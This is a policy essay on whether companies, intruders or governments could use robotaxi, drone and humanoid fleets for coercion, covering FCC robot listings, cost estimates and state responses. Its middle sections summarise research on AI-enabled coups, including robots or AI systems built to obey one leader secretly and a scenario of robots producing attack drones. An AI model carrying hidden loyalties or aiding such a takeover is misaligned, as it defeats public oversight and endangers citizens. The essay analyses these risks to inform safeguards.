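Some exemptions have more to do with security than others. The military's list of cleared drones, Blue UAS, involves "rigorous security testing", according to Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination*. A drone made in the United States can also qualify if at least 65 percent of its components, by cost, are American. That requirement would exclude some foreign suppliers, but American-made drones can also have insecure software.

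Otherwise, a manufacturer can apply for a conditional approval, which requires a plan to move production to the United States. By 21 July 2026, 15 companies had received one for drones or drone equipment (FCC, 2026). The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, considers these drones safe as long as the company keeps to its production plan and passes updated vetting. If the company falls behind on the plan, its drones go back on the list, even if nobody has found anything wrong with them.

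The same month, the FCC (2026) asked for comments on a stricter measure against what it calls military-grade foreign drones. It would block sales of models that the FCC had already approved, though people could still fly drones they owned. The possible categories include:

- drones that can fly in swarms
- drones with thermal cameras or lidar
- drones that can spray certain chemicals
- docking stations
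- drones that weigh 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more

The weight limit would cover a foreign drone as heavy as Amazon's MK30 but not one as light as Wing's, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the 1932 French proposal on airliners. Swarming and docking stations are better signs that a fleet could be used for coercion, because they help one person use many drones repeatedly, but they are also very useful for delivering parcels.

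### Robots that somebody could commandeer

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the list. The security agencies behind the decision found that attackers could use data from such robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots", according to the FCC (2026). This is the clearest official statement so far that someone could remotely repurpose civilian robots.

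Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* sets out the definition. A robot counts if it:

- moves around on the ground
- can work at a distance from a human operator
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock
- has a sensor, a network connection and software that controls functions such as navigation

This includes humanoids, robot dogs, robot vacuum cleaners, sidewalk delivery robots and most mobile warehouse robots. It excludes cars, drones, medical devices and robots bolted to a factory floor, some because other rules cover them.

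A robot avoids the FCC's ban if it is made in the United States and enough of its components, by cost, are American. The threshold is 65 percent, rising to 75 percent in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* explains that it doesn't matter who designed the robot. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* notes that a foreign company's robot may escape the ban if the company produces it in the United States.

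This requirement is poorly suited to preventing remote takeover because it depends on where robots are made. A Chinese company could comply by building humanoids in Ohio, mostly from American parts, and still update them from Hangzhou. An American company that built its robots in Germany would need an exemption, even if only its staff in Boston could update them. The connected vehicle rule is better suited because it is based on who controls the company that supplies the software.

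Only the Department of War can exempt a robot, and companies must apply by 1 January 2028. Their applications must describe their owners, their suppliers and their plans for American factories, including how many people they will hire. Justin Stewart, a security specialist, told Consumer Reports that "there is not one question about encryption, or authentication." Morrison Foerster notes that the department will still assess whether each product is a security risk, but it seems unlikely to do this well from the information in these applications.

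The ban also doesn't apply to existing robots. If the 50 humanoids in the example city were a Chinese model that the FCC had approved before July 2026, the company could keep them and buy more of the same model. The FCC (2026) says the listing doesn't affect sales to the federal government either, although other laws may limit them.

### Why the banned machines still get updates

FCC rules that took effect in December 2025 bar the manufacturer of a listed machine from making even small changes to a model the FCC has already approved. Because this would have stopped security fixes, the FCC waived the rule for drones in January 2026 and for robots on the day it listed them. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) and *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allow updates to continue until at least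 1 January 2029.

The waivers cover updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", which the FCC takes to include any update that keeps the machines working. Manufacturers generally don't have to file the smallest changes with the FCC. A company can therefore keep sending new software to robots that officials think somebody could commandeer, in many cases without telling the FCC.

The waivers are probably still the right decision, because a robot that never gets security fixes becomes easier for outsiders to attack. But with the waivers in place, the listing limits how many new foreign models enter the country without limiting what manufacturers can do with the robots already there. In October the FCC also allowed hardware changes to an approved robot for the first time, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

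### The robotics bills

Two bills in Congress would restrict which robots the government can buy. The GUARD Act would stop the military from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries. The House included it in the annual defense bill that it passed on 22 July 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*. The American Security Robotics Act would ban the whole federal government from buying and operating such robots. Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced it, said that Chinese robots threaten privacy and national security. Ghosh (2026), in *The Dominance of Chinese Humanoid Robotics and a Rare Bi-Partisan Congressional Bill*, suspects that it is also meant to protect American companies that have fallen behind. Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026.

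A third bill, from June, would have required security agencies to assess humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries. Any they hadn't reviewed within a year would have gone on the Covered List automatically (Babushahi's *Chinese robots under fire as US lawmakers propose import ban*). The FCC's listing the following month was much broader, since it applied to robots from every foreign country without waiting for individual reviews.

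### China's limits on Teslas, and a narrower Lithuanian law

China has had similar worries about an American company. In 2021 its military barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the company would be shut down if it used its cars to spy. The next year, the seaside resort of Beidaihe kept Teslas out for about two months around the time Communist Party leaders usually meet there.

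Tesla began storing its Chinese data in China. In April 2024 a Chinese industry association announced that several of Tesla's models had met data security requirements, and some places lifted their restrictions on Teslas. The requirements covered things such as blurring faces and keeping cabin data inside the car, so meeting them is little evidence of whether Tesla could stop its cars remotely.

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that bars Chinese suppliers from remote access to the control systems of larger solar, wind and battery plants. The plants can keep their Chinese equipment as long as the manufacturer can't operate it from abroad. This rule addresses the stated danger much better than one based on where a machine was made. But it works because a local company can run a solar plant without the manufacturer, which is not true of most robotaxi fleets.

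### Weaknesses, guesses and industrial policy

The American case against foreign robots rests partly on real security flaws. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* lists the incidents that security agencies cited. In the best-known incident, a researcher gained control of 7,000 robot vacuums made by DJI (SAN's *How Roombas got swept up in a ban on importing robots*). The researcher had reportedly only wanted to steer one vacuum with a game controller.

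| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 robot vacuums under one researcher's control | one person can reach thousands of machines at once | whether a government would do this |
| A flaw that might have spread from one humanoid to others nearby | an attacker could take over a group of robots | whether the robots could do anything useful together |
| An apparent backdoor in Chinese robot dogs | somebody could reach their cameras and controls | whether it was there for spying or by carelessness |
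| Chinese hackers inside American infrastructure networks | China prepares for sabotage | whether it would use cars or robots |
| Chinese security laws | China can order a company to help | whether it has ever ordered one to misuse a vehicle |

The evidence about cars is weaker. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes researchers who broke into a car's connected systems and unlocked features such as faster acceleration and heated seats. The details match a 2023 experiment on a Tesla, an American car, in which the researchers had physical access to the car's computer. Such an experiment shows that car software has flaws, but not that China could control cars remotely.

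None of the incidents involved a government taking over a fleet, so the central fear remains hypothetical. That doesn't make the fear unreasonable, because a government that planned to take over a fleet in a war would avoid revealing beforehand that it could.

Industrial policy explains much of the rest. In August 2026 the government took some foreign power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, off the Covered List because they qualified for an American tax credit (FCC, 2026). Qualifying for the credit did not make them harder to hack. The FCC also cites more than $4 billion of investment in American drone and related companies as a benefit of the drone listing. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the agency the leading edge of "security-driven industrial policy".

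The CCIA, a technology industry group, argues that the FCC should target identifiable threats, and estimates that the FCC's 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years (CCIA 2026). The group's members sell many of the affected products, so the estimate may be high. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to SecurityWeek.

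However, building factories at home can also serve security, because a country that depends on foreign robots is open to pressure from anyone who can stop the supply. The Chinese companies Unitree and Agibot together shipped about two-thirds of the world's humanoids in 2025, while American makers each shipped a few hundred at most. But a supply cutoff is a different danger from remote takeover and needs different evidence.

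### Whether the reasoning applies to American companies

The argument for applying the same reasoning to American companies is that they have the same capacity. An American company that writes its cars' driving software could do everything the Commerce Department fears from a Chinese one. The department also worries that driving software is too opaque for anyone to find the line of code behind a decision, and that is as true of Waymo's cars as of Baidu's. If anything, the company in the example city has more control than a foreign supplier, because it also runs the fleet software and the depots.

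The counterargument is that the government's case depended on both the company's capacity and the risk that a hostile state could secretly order the company to use it, with no independent court to stop this. American companies answer to American courts, which can seize their assets and imprison their executives. A foreign government at war might also willingly sacrifice a carmaker, while company leaders who used their fleet for coercion would be sacrificing themselves.

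American companies have sometimes refused their own government. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government can force a company to write and sign software. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse its government. But a city in a dispute with Washington might not be reassured that its robotaxi company answers to federal authorities.

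Courts are also slow compared with a fleet, which could begin and end a blockade in a day, long before a trial. The prospect of prison surely deters most executives in advance, but deterrence works less well when the abuse is hard to notice or the penalty is small. For example, Uber used its Greyball software to evade Portland's inspectors for about two weeks in December 2014 and paid no fine for it.

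American ownership also doesn't keep hostile governments out. The Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon hid their attacks on American infrastructure behind hijacked routers, most of them old models from two American brands, Cisco and Netgear. The hackers needed routers with flaws, whoever had made them. A foreign government that wanted to stop the example city's cars could try to steal the company's signing keys or recruit its shift manager.

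China and a local company have different motives, though. China has no obvious interest in a city's tax on robotaxi rides, and would probably save any access it had for a crisis. The local company cares a great deal about the tax and deals with the council every year. The foreign danger is therefore likely to be rare and severe, while the domestic one is more likely to be small and frequent. A ban makes some sense against the foreign danger, because nobody can discipline a foreign government through the courts. It would be excessive against the domestic one, because a city can use permits, audits and fines instead, and a ban would deprive residents of a service they use every day.

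The finding about capacity from the foreign cases, and some of the tools used in them, also apply to domestic companies. The connected vehicle rule requires companies to declare that they comply, and Volvo had to discuss its governance and data security before it could keep selling cars. A city or state could ask any large fleet company, whatever its nationality, to declare each year who can send orders or updates to the whole fleet, who can overrule them, and which outsiders have access. Inspectors could check the declaration against the fleet's access records, and a company that made a false declaration could lose its permit.

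## Whether a fleet gives its owner meaningful coercive power

Knowing who can command a fleet matters only if the fleet gives that person power worth worrying about. Coercive power is meaningful here if its holder could change an important decision and keep what it gained. A company that ruins a city's evening and loses its permit the next day doesn't qualify. The argument that a fleet does give its owner meaningful power has six premises:

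1. The fleet can do serious harm.
2. Only a few people need to agree to use it.
3. The existing limits don't bind the owner.
4. Outsiders would get little warning.
5. The fleet would hold out against the state's response for long enough.
6. The threat would gain the owner more than it cost.

The first four hold up fairly well in the example city. The company's 800 available cars couldn't gridlock the city, but they could block many of its most important streets for much of a day. One shift manager may be able to send them all. The company can redraw its own geofence, and regulators can do little more than punish it afterward. If the company used an ordinary order, the city would probably find out only once the cars were already moving.

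The fifth and sixth premises are much weaker today, though some researchers think that advanced AI could strengthen both.

### Small forces and private armies

Much of the case for concern comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI better than top human experts at work such as weapons design and political strategy could let a handful of people, or even one, seize control of a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems and robots could replace those people, and developers could build the machines to obey one leader, openly or in secret.

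In one of their illustrative routes to a coup, a company automates its own workforce and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, which attack key officials and then patrol the capital.

The company wouldn't have to defeat the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with very few soldiers, and give three examples: 150 in Gabon in 1963, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only 10 in Ghana in 1981. The Gabonese coup, which actually took place in February 1964, is a poor example because French troops put the president back in power within days. The other two examples are sound, but soldiers carried out those coups, and the rest of the army let them.

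In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh and says that soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. A coup therefore succeeds when its leaders convince the army that it has already succeeded. A tenth of the forces could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing.

A robotaxi company can't easily convince soldiers that other soldiers have changed sides. Parking its cars around a parliament would give them no reason to think so. The cars might still help someone who already had soldiers, or someone trying to stop those soldiers. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, local authorities parked garbage trucks and other heavy vehicles outside barracks to keep the troops in.

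Davidson and colleagues also concede that others would notice a private army today and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one. Their scenario depends on AI and robots that can design and manufacture weapons without human workers. They recommend judging machines by their potential uses, so robots that a company could quickly repurpose for a coup would need safeguards similar to those for military systems. This resembles Groves's argument about airliners, but it is a better test because it includes how quickly and secretly someone could convert the machine, as well as what the machine can carry.

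### Musk's "robot army"

On Tesla's earnings call in October 2025, Elon Musk asked, "do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army?" He was referring to the Optimus humanoids that Tesla hopes to build in large numbers. The remark came at the end of an answer about how hard it is to bring Optimus to market (Electrek, 2025).

Musk's job was at issue. Shareholders were about to vote on a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion in stock, which could raise his stake from 13 percent to nearly 29 percent (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*). Two firms that advise investors on how to vote had recommended rejecting it, and Musk said he wasn't comfortable building the robots if shareholders could then oust him. He wanted enough votes to sway the company's decisions but thought shareholders should still be able to fire him if he went "insane" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Musk Hijacks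 Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan*). The plan passed with 75 percent of the vote (Michigan Public, 2025).

Musk seems to have meant a large workforce by "army," and nothing in his remark suggests a plan to coerce anyone. But he was right that it matters who can remove the person in charge. A chief executive with 13 percent of the votes can give the robots orders as easily as one with a majority, but the votes determine whether anyone can replace a chief executive who gives bad orders.

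Tesla shareholders' ability to outvote Elon Musk may soon weaken. He holds roughly 20 percent of the votes at Tesla and about 85 percent at SpaceX (Chittum, *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk*, 2026). If the two companies merged at their recent valuations, he could have an estimated 56 percent of the combined votes (Mullick, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*, 2026), and the other shareholders could no longer outvote him. Tesla's chair said on 3 December that there was no merger agreement yet (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

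A blockade would be over before shareholders could call a meeting to stop it. If enough of them objected, they could do more about a company that pressured its critics for years.

### What the state could do in response

A fleet on a public street is easier to deal with than a private army in a hidden factory because it needs roads, electricity, a mobile network and a permit, none of which the company controls. The times in this table are rough guesses for the example city.

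| Response | When it would take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Push or tow the cars | within a few hours at the most urgent places, about 20 hours for all 800 | the city needs enough tow trucks |
| Take over the control room and have staff recall the cars | hours | the control room may be in another state |
| Arrest whoever gave the order | hours to days | the cars stay where they are |
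| Suspend the permit | the same day | only the company can make the cars obey |
| Cut the fleet's mobile connection | about an hour | it also blocks any order to leave |
| Bring in the National Guard | about a day | troops take time to assemble |
| Cut power to the depots | a day or two | parked cars use little power |
| Freeze the company's accounts | days | too slow to end a short blockade |

None of these would work at once, so the cars could block the streets for some hours. Whether that is long enough depends on the demand. In many California cities, for example, a council must normally wait at least five days after an ordinance is introduced before passing it. It can act faster in an emergency, but only with a four-fifths vote. The city would probably have cleared the streets before the council could lawfully repeal the robotaxi tax. The company would have only the council's promise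 to repeal it, which the council could break once fire engines could move again.

The company could avoid this problem by making its threat weeks ahead. But the police would then have the same weeks to prepare.

Blockades can last much longer if the authorities hesitate. Starting in January 2022, several hundred trucks and other vehicles occupied the center of Ottawa for about three weeks to protest against Canada's COVID-19 rules. Many drivers were living in their trucks, some with children, and towing companies were reluctant to help. On 14 February the federal government invoked emergency powers that let it compel towing companies to work and banks to freeze accounts. Police cleared the streets within a week. In 2024 a federal court ruled that the government had been unreasonable to invoke those powers, so a government can't assume it will be able to use them next time.

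The police would have less reason to hesitate before towing empty robotaxis, since nobody would get hurt and there would be no crowd of sympathizers around the cars. On the other hand, some of Ottawa's drivers left when the police threatened them with fines and arrest, and such threats would have no effect on an empty car.

A commercial fleet would have no chance against the national armed forces. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, and a robotaxi company has no weapons.

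### What the threat would cost the company

At 24,000 rides a day, a tax of $1 a ride would cost the company about $8.8 million a year, or $88 million over ten years. If a fifth of its $175 million annual revenue is profit and its 1,000 cars cost $100,000 each, losing its permit and its cars would cost it $450 million: $350 million in profit over ten years and $100 million for the cars. The tax rate, profit margin and car price are all guesses.

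If the company always carries out its threat when the council refuses, the threat pays only if

p × 88 > (1 − p) × 450

where p is the chance that the council gives in. That chance would have to be above about 84 percent. In the disputes between states that Pauly studied, the stronger side got its way 36 percent of the time.

A company could bluff instead. If the council gave in 36 percent of the time, a bluff would be worth about $32 million on average. The company would profit on average only if the chance of being reported and losing everything were below about 7 percent, and a threat to a whole council would almost certainly leak. These estimates also leave out the risks of prison and of losing permits in other cities, which make the threat even less attractive.

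A company has better ways to get what it wants than using its fleet for coercion. Uber and Lyft overcame a local rule in Austin, Texas, by leaving the city and lobbying, both of which were legal, without using cars to block streets. The rule required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Voters upheld it in May 2016, and both companies stopped serving the city two days later. The next year the state legislature replaced local rules like Austin's with its own, which didn't require fingerprints, and the companies came back.

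The sixth premise is more plausible for someone who doesn't mind losing the business, such as a foreign government in a war, an intruder who never owned the business, or a chief executive who already expects prison or bankruptcy. Regulators can create this problem too, because a company that is certain to lose its permit next month has much less to lose from a blockade. A regulator that wants to close a fleet should therefore get most of the cars off the streets before the final decision.

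### When the state is weak or takes the company's side

The case against a fleet giving its owner meaningful coercive power depends on the police being able and willing to act. In September 2022 a coalition of gangs blocked Haiti's main fuel terminal and demanded that the prime minister, Ariel Henry, resign. The blockade lasted nearly two months, and Henry stayed in office. In March 2024, with Henry abroad, gang attacks shut the main airport, and he agreed to resign. The gangs had rifles, which a fleet company doesn't, but Haiti's experience suggests that blocking a few essential places can work where the police are weaker than the blockaders.

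Company towns are a different problem, because the state may be strong but side with the company. In July 1892, during a labor dispute, Carnegie Steel sent 300 private guards from the Pinkerton agency to its plant in Homestead, Pennsylvania. The workers fought them, at least ten people died, and the guards surrendered the same day. The governor then sent about 8,500 militiamen, who protected the plant while the company reopened it with replacement workers. The strike collapsed that fall.

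The company's own force had failed, and the company won because an official sent a much larger one. An assessor should therefore ask whether the mayor, the police chief or the governor depends on the company for money, jobs or footage. If officials collude with the company, most of the responses in the table above become unavailable. Higher levels of government or the courts could still step in, but a local resident might wait months for help.

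The other reply is that future fleets will include far more humanoids, which could climb stairs, open doors and stand in a row. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) reports that Musk has said Tesla will build millions of them in the coming years. If a million were spread across the United States in proportion to population, a city of a million people would have about 2,900, or six for every police officer on duty in the example city.

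For now this fleet doesn't exist. Tesla aims to deliver its first robots to customers in late 2027 and is still struggling with their hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Some roboticists also doubt that factories want humanoids. BNN Bloomberg quotes RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that makes factory robots, as saying that the human body didn't evolve for manufacturing. Scaringe has a competing product to sell, but if that view is right, more of the robots will be specialized machines of little use outside a factory.

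To use a million humanoids as a single force, Tesla would also need to keep the kind of remote access to them that Ruter worried about in its buses.

### One threat, from demand to outcome

Three weeks before the council votes on the tax, the company's chief executive privately tells the mayor that the cars may have trouble staying clear of the fire stations if the tax passes.

The mayor tells the police chief and the city attorney. They think it is attempted extortion, but their only evidence is one conversation, which the executive denies. The city prepares anyway by signing agreements with towing companies, finding places to park some fire engines away from their stations, and asking the state to be ready to suspend the permit. The council passes the tax.

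That evening the executive has a shift manager send the cars to block the city's fire stations. The city's 20 tow trucks can together remove 40 cars an hour. If there are 30 stations and three cars have to be removed to open each one, clearing them all takes a little over two hours. Some crews don't wait, because a fire engine can push a car out of the way.

A city this size might get about 30 ambulance calls in those two hours. At typical American rates it would have about three cardiac arrests a day outside hospitals, so the chance of at least one before the stations are open is roughly one in four. Traffic stays bad elsewhere until morning. Some people could die, though probably not many.

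By midnight the police are in the company's control room, and frightened staff have recalled most of the cars. The tax stays in place, the state suspends the permit, and prosecutors now have the blockade as evidence in addition to the conversation.

The executive would have done better to stop after talking to the mayor. If the mayor had believed the threat and quietly dropped the tax, the company would have won without moving a car, and the public might never have found out. The mayor would also have had good reason to expect another private threat, this time over parking. In the example city, private threats seem a bigger danger than the blockade, and they are easy to guard against. The city could require officials to report any threat involving the fleet. It could also practice clearing cars from a fire station, since a mayor who has watched that drill is less likely to be frightened.

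### Verdicts by target and controller

| Target | Company's leaders | Intruder or hostile government | Government that requisitions the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual | yes | possibly, though other uses seem likelier | yes |
| A workforce | some, mainly by replacing workers | little | yes, during a strike |
| A city | for hours, with little chance of a lasting gain | can disrupt it, but would struggle to bargain | yes, if a higher government is in control |
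| A national government | no, unless the state is weak | only as part of a larger attack | one branch might use it against another |

A fleet already gives a company meaningful power over some **individuals**, because the company can cancel or interrupt one person's rides and pass this off as a fault. It could turn this into a threat with just a hint, especially if it also knew where the person had been. The company has less power over someone who owns a car, and more over a disabled passenger whose bus no longer runs.

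A fleet gives its owner power over a **workforce** mostly because it can replace workers. American employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay, but they may not threaten to close a plant because its workers want a union. Under Wertheimer's test, replacing strikers is therefore hard bargaining, while threatening to bring in robots if people unionize could be coercion. In the example city, 500 robots can't do most of the company's jobs. The mechanics and cleaners also have some power, since the cars would soon stop running without them.

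The company could hurt a city badly for a few hours but would struggle to gain anything lasting from it. It would have more power if the city gave up its buses, but that power would come more from the company's right to leave than from its ability to block streets.

No current fleet could coerce the national government of a country with a loyal army and working courts. The best historical evidence against this comes from Chile, where truck owners stopped work in October 1972. Shopkeepers and many professionals joined them, and President Salvador Allende brought generals into the cabinet to end the strike. Another truckers' strike was under way when the army overthrew him in September 1973. But the truck owners numbered in the thousands, had powerful allies and acted during a deep economic crisis, and it still took the army to remove Allende. A single company would need similar help to coerce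 a government.

### When the government takes the fleet

Governments have long requisitioned vehicles. In September 1914 the French army used about 600 Paris taxis to carry soldiers toward the Battle of the Marne. In California, the governor may commandeer private property in a declared emergency if the state pays a reasonable price. Presidents have less freedom when no law authorizes a seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills because Congress hadn't given him the authority.

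This power has good uses. A thousand robotaxis could help evacuate a hospital before a hurricane, and nobody would have to persuade a thousand drivers to go toward the storm.

The same cars could also block the streets around a demonstration, refuse rides to people heading there and film anyone who arrived on foot. The police could stop a company from doing this. If the government did it, the police would be helping, so only courts, voters and the people who run the fleet could stop it, and the demonstration might be over before a court ruled.

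In the AXRP interview, Davidson makes a similar point about coups. A company would have to hide that its AI was loyal to it, and someone might find out years later, while a head of state could install obedient systems openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step. Davidson also notes that a company has the advantage of getting access to its most powerful AI before anyone else.

A government that takes a fleet still needs people who know how to run it. Engineers may refuse, as Apple did when told to help unlock an iPhone, but a requisition order protects them legally if they obey and penalizes them if they don't. The law that allows requisition should therefore specify what the fleet can be used for. It could permit evacuation and medical transport, forbid using the fleet against public assemblies, and end each requisition after a few days unless a court or legislature extends it.

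### What would change these verdicts

| Target | Fleet size | Autonomy | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual | more power if the fleet replaces other transport | more if software handles complaints and nobody can overrule it | less if people can demand a reason for exclusion and appeal |
| A workforce | more with thousands of capable humanoids | much more if robots can repair and clean the fleet | less if employers can't permanently replace strikers |
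| A city | more as cars outnumber tow trucks and police | more if cars have no manual controls and staff can't recall them | less if a second person must approve mass orders and police can move any car |
| A national government | more with millions of humanoids under one command | much more if factories can make weapons without workers | less if several companies share the market and outsiders inspect the factories |

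Fleet growth alone would take a long time to change the conclusion for a city. Musk's pay plan includes a target of a million robotaxis in service. If they were all in the United States and spread evenly by population, a city of a million people would have about 2,900, nearly three times as many as the example city has. Gridlocking the example city would take about 65,000, according to the Manhattan model. Having that many robotaxis per person nationwide would take about 22 million.

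Greater autonomy could change these conclusions sooner. In the example city, the outcome depended on staff who recalled the cars when the police arrived and who could still overrule the driving system. If the company had replaced them with software that obeyed only the chief executive, the police would have found nobody in the control room who could recall the cars. A permit could prevent this by requiring a recall command that works without the company's cooperation, with the key held by someone outside the company. That person could also misuse the command, so it should only be able to send the cars back to their depots.
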